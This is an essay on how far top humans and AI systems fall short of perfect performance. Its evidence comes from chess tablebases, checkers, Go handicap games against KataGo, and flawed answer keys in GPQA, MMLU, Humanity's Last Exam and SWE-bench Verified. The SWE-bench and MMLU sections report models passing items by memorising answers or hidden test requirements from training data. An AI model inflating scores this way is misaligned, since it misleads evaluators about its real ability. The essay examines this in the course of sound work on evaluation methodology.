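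The choice of human score determines whether o3 counts as better than people. o3 scored 77% on its first attempt. Since it had only one attempt, it should be compared with the human score of 73%, which puts it slightly ahead. Comparing it with the better-known 91% would put it 14 points behind.

Even the like-for-like comparison doesn't show whether o3 solved the puzzles the way their designers intended. Beger and colleagues asked it to state the rule it had used and compared its answers with rules that people had written down. When o3 could also run programs, it scored 75.6%, but about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or relied on an accident of the examples, such as which colour had the higher code number. For people the share was about 7%, though another 19% of their rules were missing or too unclear to judge. o3 gave both a correct grid and the intended rule on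 about 55% of the items. People did so on about 67% if their missing or unclear rules were like the rest, and on about 54% if none of those rules were right.

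## How far the best players are from perfect play

Much of the argument about ImageNet was over which labels were right. Board games leave less room for such disputes, because the rules determine who has won, and in some positions a computer can work out the correct moves with certainty. This makes games the best place to measure how often top experts are wrong.

Perfect play never worsens the result a player can force against any opponent. Every chess position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black or a draw. A move is an error in the strict sense if it turns a forced win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Nobody can compute the result for most chess positions, but computers have done so for positions with only a few pieces.

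### Counting errors in solved chess endings

An endgame tablebase lists the correct result for every position with up to a certain number of pieces. Its makers work backwards from positions where the game is over, such as checkmates. They mark the positions from which a player can reach one of these in a single move, then the positions from which every move leads to a loss, and continue until they have dealt with every position. Tablebases for six pieces are manageable, but those for seven take up more than a hundred terabytes.

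Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used a six-piece tablebase to check people's chess moves. They took about 200 million games between amateurs on an internet server and about a million tournament games between the world's strongest players. For every position with six or fewer pieces, they looked up whether the player's move was a blunder, meaning that it worsened the result. They excluded lost positions, where no move can make things worse, which left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by tournament players.

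They did not use an ordinary chess engine to judge moves, although engines play far better than people. An engine may rank one move above another when both lead to the same result, so a player who chooses the lower-ranked move has not necessarily made a mistake.

Their measure of a position's difficulty is simple. If a position has n legal moves and b of them are blunders, its blunder potential is β = b/n, the chance that a player moving at random would blunder. Real players do much better than that. Anderson and colleagues found that the blunder rate roughly follows

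blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

where c is how many times likelier a player is to pick any given sound move than any given blunder. The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the tournament players. Putting those values into the formula gives these approximate error rates:

| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Amateurs | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
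| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 70% | 13.5% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

The difference between the columns is not purely one of skill, because the amateurs had only three minutes each for a whole game.

Even the strongest players blunder about one time in twelve when nine in ten of the possible moves are blunders, which is a blunder potential of 0.9. Players rated 2700 blundered more often in such positions than amateurs rated 1200 did at a blunder potential of 0.3. Among amateurs rated from 1200 to 1800, adding 0.2 to the blunder potential raised the error rate by more than the 600-point difference in rating lowered it.

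Anderson and colleagues tested how well each factor predicts a blunder, using a set of amateur decisions in which exactly half were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Measures of the position's difficulty predicted the outcome with 75% accuracy, the two players' ratings with 55%, and the time left on the clock with 53%. Adding ratings and time to difficulty did not improve accuracy. When they compared decisions in one identical position at a time, predictions from rating alone were 62% accurate, so skill does matter once difficulty is held constant.

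Skill still matters a lot in chess. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1800 should score 0.97 per game against one rated 1200. Small differences per move add up over a game. A player who errs 1% of the time has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 30 decisions, compared with 86% for a player who errs 6.3% of the time. This is another reason to state which tasks an error rate came from when measuring human level, since grandmasters look fallible in hard endings and almost perfect in easy ones.

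Difficulty also varied between players. In a few common positions, stronger amateurs blundered more often than weaker ones. The player had a forced win in these positions and nothing to gain from giving it up, and Anderson and colleagues have no explanation. People are only moderately good at recognising difficulty. In an online quiz, 720 chess players saw pairs of positions and guessed which one had led to a blunder. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for a model that relied mostly on blunder potential.

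### A near-perfect record at checkers

Tablebases cover only the last part of a chess game. In checkers (draughts on an 8 × 8 board), we can compare a great player's career with the correct result of the whole game.

Marion Tinsley dominated checkers from the 1950s until the 1990s. Schaeffer (1996), in *Marion Tinsley*, counts seven losses in the last 45 years of Tinsley's life, over thousands of games. Two of them came in a 1992 match against Chinook, a program Schaeffer's team had built. Tinsley won that match with four wins and 33 draws. Their 1994 rematch stood at six draws when Tinsley withdrew because of illness.

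In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues later proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. They computed the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the start of the game until every line they needed led into that database. The proof covers only part of the game's 5 × 10^20 positions, but it provides a strategy that never loses. They also compared the main lines with human experts' written analysis and found only unimportant errors, so on those lines at least, the experts' shared knowledge was already close to perfect.

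Since perfect play in checkers leads to a draw, nobody can beat a perfect opponent, and Tinsley rarely lost to anyone. But his losses may undercount his errors, because a mistake does no harm if the opponent fails to exploit it. Most of his opponents played for a draw, whereas Chinook took risks to create winning chances. It beat him in two of 39 games, or about 5%, while people had beaten him in well under 1%. Tinsley was 65 by then, so age may explain part of the difference, although knowledgeable players told Schaeffer that he was as strong as ever. The number of games he lost to people is also slightly uncertain. Schaeffer's figures imply five, while the 2007 paper gives three for 1950 to 1991.

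The record also leaves out wins that Tinsley missed or chose not to pursue. According to Schaeffer, Tinsley in old age would win as many games as he needed and then draw the rest, sometimes from winning positions. At his best he saw further ahead than Chinook. In 1990, as soon as Chinook played its tenth move, he told Schaeffer that the move was a mistake. Chinook would have had to search 60 moves ahead to find that it was losing.

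### Rating players by the value their moves lose

No proof of perfect play exists for a complete game of chess, so researchers use a strong engine as an approximate judge. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) developed a way to rate players by the quality of their moves instead of their results. One advantage is that this provides more data, since a professional may play only 50 games in a year but make about 30 important decisions in each, which gives about 1,500 moves to judge.

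The method has several steps, which Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, sets out. An engine, in this case Rybka 3, gives each reasonable move a value in pawns. The analyst works out how much value the player's choice lost compared with the best move. Losses count for more in balanced positions, because people are more careful there. If both values are positive, the scaled loss is

log(1 + value of the best move) − log(1 + value of the move played)

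using natural logarithms. Dropping from an advantage of 0.2 pawns to none costs log(1.2) = 0.18. Dropping from 3.0 pawns to 2.8 costs log(4/3.8) = 0.05, although the loss in pawns is the same.

The analyst then fits two numbers that describe the player's choices. One reflects how well the player distinguishes moves of similar value, and the other how reliably the player avoids bad moves. The analyst uses them to predict the player's average error on a fixed set of world championship games, so that players who faced easier positions do not get better ratings for it. The last step converts the average error into a rating:

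rating = 3571 − 15413 × average error

Players rated 2700 had a predicted average error of 0.0572. The rule gives them a rating of 3571 − 15413 × 0.0572 = 2689, which is close to their real rating. For players rated 2200, the average error was 0.0883 and the rule gives 2210. The higher-rated players therefore lose about a third less value per move. Under the rule, each reduction of 0.01 in the average error adds 154 rating points.

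Individual results are noisy. Regan's method rates Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov's combined play in their 1984 world championship match at 2588 over the first nine games and 3002 over the next twenty, with 95% intervals that do not overlap. They are unlikely to have improved by 400 points within one match, so the difference probably comes partly from the kind of games they played. The method is steadier over larger samples. In 21 of the strongest tournaments from 1996 to 2012, the players' average official rating was 2760 and their combined move-quality rating was 2742.

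### The rating of perfect play

A player with an average error of zero would get a rating of 3571, so Regan puts perfect play just under 3600. This estimate defines perfect play by the evaluations of Rybka 3 searching to a depth of 13. Zero error means never choosing a move that the engine scores below its top choice. If a stronger player found a better move that the engine undervalued, the method would count it as an error and lower that player's rating. The estimate also extrapolates from a straight line fitted to players rated between 2200 and 2700, far below 3571.

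Regan also gives a supporting argument that does not use the line. If a player rated 2800 can draw one game in fifty against any opponent, even a perfect one, that player scores at least 0.01 points per game. By the Elo formula, the opponent's rating is then at most 400 × log10(99) ≈ 798 points higher, or about 3598. The argument assumes the draw rate of one in fifty, which no one can check against a perfect opponent.

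*CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), a set of course notes from Regan's university, the University at Buffalo, updates this argument with a modern engine. The notes call a strategy top-class if it scores at least 0.25 per game against every possible opponent, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 190 points. If the engine Stockfish 17 is top-class, which the notes consider plausible, no player can be rated higher than the 3800s. The notes suggest that perfect play would be rated between 3500 and 4000.

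Other methods give very different answers. The notes contain extrapolations of two measures of human play to perfect play. A straight line fitted to the average error in games from late 2024 reaches zero at a rating of 3193, which is below current engines. The line for the share of moves that match the engine's first choice reaches 100% above 5000, but 100% is the wrong target because strong engines agree on the best move only about 75% of the time. The engine analysis behind both lines had a strength of about 3100 to 3200, and any estimate above 3100 needs other evidence, according to the notes.

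Another way to estimate the rating of perfect play is to extrapolate from search depth. One engine gained about 66 rating points for each extra half-move (a move by one player) that it looked ahead, and was rated about 2,900 at a depth of 20. At that rate, perfect play would be rated roughly 6,900 if seeing to the end of the game takes 80 half-moves, and roughly 10,000 if it takes 128. These figures are probably too high, because gains from searching deeper are likely to shrink.

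A simple calculation also gives an upper limit on the rating of perfect play. A player who picks at random among three sensible moves each turn, one of which is always correct, would get through a 40-move game without an error once in 3^40 attempts, and would then at least draw. Perfect play can therefore be rated at most about 7,750 points above this player. If the random player is no better than the human record of 2882, perfect play is below about 10,600. The limit is higher for longer games.

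| Basis of the estimate | Rating of perfect play |
|---|---|
| Zero average error, straight line, 2024 games | 3193 |
| Zero average error as judged by Rybka 3 | 3571 |
| A 2800 player draws one game in fifty | At most 3598 |
| Stockfish 17 scores 0.25 against anyone | At most the 3800s |
| Full agreement with an engine's first choice | Above 5000 |
| Gains from deeper search continue to the end of the game | 6,900 to 10,000 |
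| A random choice among three sensible moves, over 40 moves | At most 10,600 |

How much of the scale people have covered depends on which estimate is right. The human range of about 2,080 points is 75% of the distance from a beginner to perfect play if perfect play is at 3571, 65% if it is at 4000, and 34% if it is at 6,900. The lower estimates have better support because they are based on what players can score against strong opponents. Even by those estimates, the record holder would expect to score only about one point in 54 games against a player rated 3571, and one in about 625 against a player rated 4000.

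The disagreement arises partly because many different strategies count as perfect. Suppose chess, like checkers, is a draw with perfect play. A player who picks at random among the drawing moves never loses, but often gives up small advantages and lets a good opponent reach a draw easily. Another perfect player always picks the drawing move that is hardest to answer, and wins far more often. Neither makes an error by the tablebase definition, yet their Elo ratings could be hundreds or thousands of points apart. A rating for perfect play is therefore meaningful only for specified opponents and a specified way of choosing among equally correct moves.

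### Handicaps as a unit

Without a handicap, people lose almost every game against a modern engine, so the results show little about how large the gap is. The handicap they need for an even contest shows more.

The open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero has versions trained to play without some of their pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) values a knight at 3.0 points, a rook at 4.6 and a queen at 9.0, and equates each point with roughly 70 Elo points. On this scale, someone who breaks even against the engine with an extra knight is about 6 × 70 = 420 Elo points stronger than someone who needs an extra queen. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) revised the values after a tournament with slow time limits. With one particular pawn as the unit, a knight was worth about 3, a bishop 3.5, a rook 4 and a queen 8. The textbook values, such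 as 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, apply to endings and not to the starting position.

The handicap that engines can give strong players has grown. An extra knight was once enough for a grandmaster to win 80% of games against Komodo. Grandmasters from the world's top fifty have since played about 180 blitz games, which last only a few minutes, against Leela with the same advantage. They drew about 15% and won none. Leela Chess Zero's *leela odds challenges on lichess queen for knight double knight odds* (2026) describes public blitz challenges that the project held that year with larger handicaps. In one, Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight, a net handicap of about 5 pawns on the 2025 scale.

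Some of this growth comes from Leela's special training for these starting positions and from fast games, which favour the machine, rather than from better chess. When each player had at least an hour, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin beat an earlier version that started without a knight, winning two games, losing one and drawing five.

Handicap games also measure skill at leading people into mistakes, which is different from closeness to perfect play. If a player starts without a queen and the position is lost, no move can make the result worse, so a perfect player by the tablebase definition could play any move. Winning from there requires the opponent to make mistakes, and a program can be better at causing them without making fewer errors itself from the normal starting position.

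### Do Go professionals err on half their moves?

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board, and the one who controls more of it wins. AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google DeepMind presented in 2017, learned the game by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. DeepMind's paper reported that the share of professional players' moves that the program's neural network rated most likely never rose much above 50%.

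Gavin Leech argues in *A ceiling for human expertise* that the best Go players must play a suboptimal move at least half the time, because AlphaGo Zero plays far better than they do and would choose a different move about half the time. Go has few rules and gives quick, objective feedback, which should make it unusually easy to master. Leech concludes that experts in more complicated fields probably make suboptimal decisions at least half the time as well.

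A different move is not necessarily a worse one, because several moves can be equally good. Husna and Müller (2025) tested this directly in *Analysing KataGo* by giving KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, endings for which an exact solver can find every winning move. On one set of 345 positions, KataGo's best network chose the locally most valuable move only 73% of the time, but every move it chose kept the win. Counting its other choices as errors would have given an error rate of 27%, although none of them changed the result. These were fairly easy endings, many with four to ten winning moves, so the difference would be smaller in harder ones.

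Chess engines also seem to fall short of perfect play. All of them are far stronger than people, yet they disagree on about a quarter of best moves. By Leech's reasoning, at least one of any two engines would be making a mistake whenever they disagree.

The 50% also describes the network's first guess. The full program searches through possible continuations before it moves, which corrects some of the network's mistakes. On 22 difficult endings, Husna and Müller found that KataGo's best network was right 58% of the time without search and 74% with a small amount of search. Some of AlphaGo Zero's disagreements with professionals were probably the network's errors.

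Another objection, from a reader of Leech's essay, was that AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and played safe moves when ahead, whereas people may also want to play interestingly. Leech doubted that this explained much, since AlphaGo's famous matches had very high stakes, but conceded that the argument has a bigger problem because it treats a game as a set of independent moves.

The rest of the argument depends on what "suboptimal" means. If it includes moves that lose a fraction of a point, professionals may well play one on half their turns. If it means throwing away a won game, the 50% figure is no evidence that they do. For forecasting when machines will outperform experts in another field, the severity of the experts' errors matters more than the number of decisions that could have been slightly better.

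### Three stones against God

Go has its own handicap, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board. Before machines overtook people, Go players used to say that a master would need about three stones to play against God. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, tested a version of this claim by playing three games against KataGo with two stones. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin won the series 2–1.

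Two stones gave Shin an estimated lead of about 18 points at the start. In the first game, KataGo's unusual second move spoiled his month of preparation, Son reported in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. Shin thought the move lost KataGo about a point. He resigned after 245 moves, 28.8 points behind. He won the second game by 4.5 points in 290 moves, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, and the third by 11.5 points in 221 moves.

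These margins give a rough idea of how much a top professional loses per move compared with KataGo. Shin gave up about 47 points in the first game, 14 in the second and 7 in the third, a total of 68 points over about 380 of his moves, or 0.18 points per move. *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* (Live in the Future, 2026) puts Shin's agreement with KataGo's preferred move at 37.5%, the highest of any professional. If that is right, he usually plays a different move from the one KataGo prefers, but loses little on average. A few bad moves, such as those in the first game, probably account for much of the total.

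The result is weak evidence that two stones make the contest even. If Shin had only a 30% chance in each game, he would still win at least two out of three 22% of the time. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that he had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice with two stones. Afterwards he said he still could not be confident of winning consistently with two stones. Before the match he had told reporters that three would give him the advantage. This suggests that the fair handicap against KataGo under these conditions is between two and three stones, fewer than the six that some analysts had suggested people might need.

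The conditions favoured Shin. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), reported that he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. KataGo also does not play riskier moves when it is behind, which Shin considered a weakness. A program trained for handicap games, as Leela is in chess, might have taken more risks and done better. A perfect player could presumably give a larger handicap than KataGo did, so the old estimate of three stones is plausible but may be too low.

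### The human mark moves

Shin also had ten years of machine play to learn from. In the second game he used an opening sequence that AlphaGo had made popular. It settled a quarter of the board in 53 moves, which left KataGo fewer chances to complicate the game. The commentator Park Jung-sang, a top-ranked professional, told the Korea Times that even three stones would have been difficult if people had not spent the past decade learning from AI.

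Something similar has probably happened in chess. AI Impacts thinks that the record rating of 2882 is higher than it would have been without engines, since top players learn from them. But the best players were improving long before that. Regan's method, which needs only the moves, gives these ratings for leading events:

| Event | Rating from move quality | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| St Petersburg, 1896 | 2390 | 2323 to 2458 |
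| New York, 1927 | 2579 | 2518 to 2639 |
| AVRO, 1938 | 2605 | 2547 to 2663 |
| 21 top tournaments, 1996 to 2012 | 2742 | 2721 to 2762 |

In terms of the formula, the average error fell by 30%, from about 0.077 to about 0.054. A program that matched the elite of 1896 would have been about 350 points short of the elite a century later. Forecasters therefore have to specify whether the machine must beat today's best person or the best person when it arrives. In Go the choice has mattered little so far, because machines improved faster than the players who studied them.

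### When the reference is wrong

All the comparisons with engines assume that the engine is right, or nearly so. The African board game awari shows that this assumption can fail. Players move stones around twelve pits and try to capture more than half of the stones. At a computer tournament in 2000, two leading programs, Marvin and Softwari, played eight games, and observers expected their play to be nearly optimal. Romein and Bal (2002), in *Awari is Solved*, computed the outcome of all 889 billion positions and used the results to check the games. Marvin had chosen a correct move 82% of the time and Softwari 87%.

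Romein and Bal counted a move as wrong if it led to fewer captures than were possible, so many of the errors did not change who won. On average, the programs lost about a quarter of a stone per move. Romein and Bal estimate that either program would lose to the database by about 27 stones to 21. Marvin won the deciding game despite making 13 wrong moves, and both programs made mistakes while following their prepared openings, sometimes as early as the third move. At one point, the experts who had annotated the games recommended an alternative to a program's move, but the database showed that their suggestion lost a stone.

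Modern programs are not perfect either. Haque (2021), in *Road to Perfection*, points out that when AlphaZero-style programs play themselves at chess or Go, the results vary. With perfect play on both sides, every game from the same starting position would have the same result, so the programs must still make mistakes. In Husna and Müller's tests, KataGo played out winning Go endings against the exact solver and kept the win in 90.8% of one set of games. It failed to solve one of the hardest puzzles even after examining more than 200,000 positions, and on some others it found the right move with a short search but abandoned it after a longer one. They also cite other researchers' programs, trained specifically to exploit KataGo's weaknesses, which beat it in more than 97% of games.

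Even an accurate engine evaluation can fail to reflect how hard a position is for people. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, studied 1,661 chess openings that Stockfish 18 evaluates as level. In many of them one side did better than the players' ratings predicted, typically by about two percentage points, and the same side tended to do better when Park repeated the measurement with different players. Stronger players may have chosen that side more often, so the positions may not be the cause. But if some level positions are harder to play, a person who steers into one that the opponent finds difficult gains an advantage that an engine-based rating leaves out.

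Using an imperfect engine as the reference can make an estimate of human error too high or too low. Good moves that the engine undervalues are counted as mistakes, and mistakes that the engine would also have made are missed. In awari, a person who had copied the program Marvin's moves exactly would have scored 100% with Marvin as the reference and 82% with the database of perfect play.

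## How often experts are wrong when the answer key is also uncertain

A database of perfect play revealed the mistakes of both awari programs and commentators. Exams, software tests and medical diagnosis have no comparable reference. People write the official answers and automatic checks, and they may be wrong. An answer-key error is a test item whose official answer or check is wrong, so a correct response is recorded as a mistake.

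### What wrong keys do to a score

Suppose that a share e of a test's keys is wrong. Someone who answers every question correctly loses the marks for those questions and scores about 1 − e. For someone who is right with probability a, the expected score is

score = a(1 − e) + em

where m is the chance of giving the same wrong answer as the key. If there are four options and people who err choose evenly among the three wrong ones, m is (1 − a)/3. The last term is then tiny, and true accuracy is roughly the score divided by 1 − e. With 6% of keys wrong, the formula gives:

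| True accuracy | Recorded score | Share of recorded mistakes that fall on questions with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66.4% | 16% |
| 95% | 89.4% | 56% |
| 99% | 93.1% | 86% |

Errors in the answer key hardly affect the measured error rate of weak performers, but they account for most of the apparent mistakes of the best ones. If a fraction e of the keyed answers are wrong, a machine trained on the test can score above 1 − e by repeating those wrong answers, so a score above that level is a warning sign that the test was in its training data.

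### What agreement between experts shows

When the answer key is unreliable, researchers can estimate experts' accuracy from how often they agree with each other. If two experts are each right with probability a, and they err independently, both are right on a² of the questions. If they also rarely make the same mistake, nearly all their agreement comes from questions they both got right, so a is about the square root of their agreement rate. Agreement of 81% suggests that each is right 90% of the time. If their accuracy differs, the same 81% could come from one expert who is always right and another who is right 81% of the time.

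This inference fails when experts make the same mistakes. Suppose two experts rely on the same outdated textbook for 10% of the questions and give the same wrong answers, while each is independently right 95% of the time on the rest. They agree on 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95² = 91% of the questions, which suggests an accuracy of 95.5%. Their real accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%, so the estimate misses more than two-thirds of their errors.

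If every question has a single right answer, at least one of two experts is wrong whenever they disagree. Their average error rate is therefore at least half their disagreement rate, whether or not their errors are independent. With 81% agreement, that minimum is 9.5%, so the square-root rule's estimate of 10% is close to the lowest error rate consistent with the data.

An expert's score on an exam is usually an agreement rate too, because another expert wrote the key.

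### GPQA and MMLU

GPQA is a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists to be hard to look up. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the human results. Skilled people from other fields got 34% right after spending an average of more than half an hour per question with full web access. People who had or were working towards doctorates in the right field got 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect. Those mistakes make up about 9% of the answers if the researchers re-marked them as correct, or about 12% if they dropped them from the count.

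Whether 65% or 74% better represents human level depends on whose mistakes these were. *Sanity Checks* attributes them to flawed questions. If that is right, 74% is closer to the experts' real accuracy. If some were the experts' own mistakes, 65% is closer to what an expert achieves in one attempt, and 74% to what the same expert might achieve with a second look. Under the agreement formula, if the question writers were only as accurate as the people who answered, 65% agreement would mean that both were right roughly 80% of the time and that about a fifth of the keys were wrong. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since the writers chose their own questions and had time to check the answers.

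Developers mostly use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Such a filter is good at removing questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose that 10% of the original keys were wrong, each checker was right 70% of the time, and wrong answers were spread evenly over the other options. Both checkers would match a correct key 49% of the time and a wrong key only 1% of the time, so about 0.2% of the surviving keys would be wrong. More wrong keys would survive if experts shared misconceptions. The filter also inflates the checkers' scores, because it keeps the questions they got right, so a fair human baseline has to come from other people. GPT-4 scored 39% on the subset when GPQA came out, and the subset has since become a standard test for much stronger models.

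MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, has more ordinary faults. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 randomly chosen questions in each subject, 5,700 in all. The experts checked whether the question and options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether it matched the answer key, looking up the original source where they could. They found faults in more than 9% of these questions. After weighting by subject, Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of the whole exam was faulty.

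Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57% of the questions. About a third of its questions had a wrong answer key, many apparently because someone had made mistakes copying from a textbook. Wrong keys alone meant that someone who answered every question correctly would score only about 67%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 60% on the original virology questions looked mediocre but was already near that maximum, and it scored 91% on the questions without faults.

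The people who check an answer key also make mistakes. Three annotators independently checked the virology questions, and Gema and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.67 for virology and 1.0 for formal logic. Because 57% of the virology questions had faults, a kappa of 0.67 means that two annotators agreed about 84% of the time on whether a question was faulty. If their errors were independent, each was right about 91% of the time.

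In MMLU's formal logic and professional law subjects, models matched the answer key about as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, or more often. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised the answers. MMLU scores now have little room to rise. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) noted in *Humanity's Last Exam* that leading models scored above 90%, while a perfect solver would get about 93.5% if it lost a mark on every faulty question.

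### Humanity's Last Exam

Phan and colleagues built a harder replacement, with 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed, and the best questions were awarded prizes from a $500,000 pool. Contributors were told to submit only questions that leading models failed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then assessed the submissions, but they did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

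Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly also appears to fail. Suppose that contributors try out 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys, and that the models match the key on 85% of the sound questions and none of the faulty ones. About 143 sound questions remain, along with all 50 faulty ones, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to 26%. This example keeps about 19% of the questions, close to the rate for the real exam, where some 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that the models failed, and human reviewers then had to find the faulty ones.

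In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific papers, checked the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using one of its AI agents and independent specialists. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

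Phan and colleagues got lower figures than FutureHouse's 29% from their own audits, in which the writers of disputed questions could reply to the reviewers. They checked 300 questions, removed or revised others with similar problems, and then checked a new sample of 300. Experts ultimately disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of the official answers. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions gave about 18%. Flagging every question with at least one dissenting expert would have raised that to 25%, so the stricter rule accounts for 7 of the 11 points between this review and FutureHouse's.

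Neither rule gives an exact count of wrong keys. If three reviewers each mistakenly object to 5% of the sound questions, a rule that requires only one objection will flag 14% of them. Letting authors reply corrects some of these mistakes, but a persuasive author can talk reviewers out of a valid objection. Some questions draw on contributors' own laboratory experience, so a conflict with published papers doesn't prove the key is wrong. If every disputed answer in the general audit were wrong, a perfect solver would score about 85% on the exam. By FutureHouse's count, the same solver would score about 71% on the chemistry and biology questions.

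Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside specialists judged each question and its answer, several models attempted it eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. For questions that looked repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose or combined them. This process repaired 1,143 questions, and the remaining 689 are still uncertain. Some repairs fixed the wording or the explanation rather than the answer, so 1,143 is not the number of wrong answers in the key.

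Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original wording or answer was wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, they made up very roughly a quarter of the exam. However, the evidence the experts saw included the models' answers. If this swayed the experts towards those answers, it also inflated the gain.

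### SWE-bench Verified

Software benchmarks use automatic tests as their answer key. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem description and the code, and it passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests taken from the project's own fix. OpenAI chose the 500 problems in 2024 from a pool of 1,699, after three engineers had reviewed each one.

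OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required one specific implementation, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested, and 5.1% had other faults.

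The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited problems that a strong model often failed, which are the most likely to be faulty. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16.4% of the 500. An engineer who solved every problem properly but couldn't guess the hidden requirements would score about 84%. The best model's score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but this slowdown is weak evidence that models had stopped improving, because scores were already close to the limit set by the faulty problems.

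Some models had learned the hidden requirements in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case the tests required a setting that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test what GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce from the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original repair or details of the problem text for some tasks. Dividing by 1 − e no longer recovers these models' true success rate, because it corrects for the faulty tests that lower their scores but not for the exposure in training that raises them.

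OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of exposure. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the older benchmark "Flawed".

### Diagnosis

In medicine, the key is usually a diagnosis that other doctors reached, sometimes with information that came later. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model plays a panel of doctors. It starts with a brief description of a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and revises its list of possible diagnoses. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) gives these results:

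| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency patients admitted to hospital | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The journal publishes these cases because they are unusual and instructive, so the physicians' 36.1% does not mean that doctors misdiagnose 64% of their patients. If one patient in a hundred is a case like these, a doctor who is right about 36% of them and 95% of routine cases is right about 94% of the time overall. Today Headline's *Microsoft AI diagnoses complex medical cases with 85% accuracy, study finds*, which covers a 2025 version of the study, notes that the journal cases include no healthy or mildly ill people. They therefore can't be used to measure how often the system would find a disease that isn't there.

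The emergency cases are more typical, but they are also a selected group. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, they include only patients who were admitted with an identifiable complaint and later received a final diagnosis, and exclude patients who went straight to intensive care.

Physicians scored considerably higher when they could use reference materials. In the 2025 version, 21 generalists averaged 19.9% on the journal cases. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that they could not use search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI. In the 2026 study, physicians scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with them. The system's best result was 85.5% in 2025 and 83.2% in 2026, so its lead fell from about 66 points to 47, mainly because the physicians could look things up.

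The physicians in the study still worked alone. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that such cases normally go to specialists or teams, and the study included neither. If five physicians each had an independent 36.1% chance of finding the diagnosis, at least one of them would find it 89% of the time. A real team's figure would be lower because its members' mistakes would overlap, as they did for the pair of ImageNet labellers. The study doesn't show whether the system is better than a good hospital team.

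The simulation probably favoured the machine too. All exchanges were in writing, so physicians could not see or examine anyone. According to Libnanews, the simulator could make up a result when a patient's file did not contain the answer to a question. The journal cases are also published with their diagnoses, so a model may have been trained on some of them.

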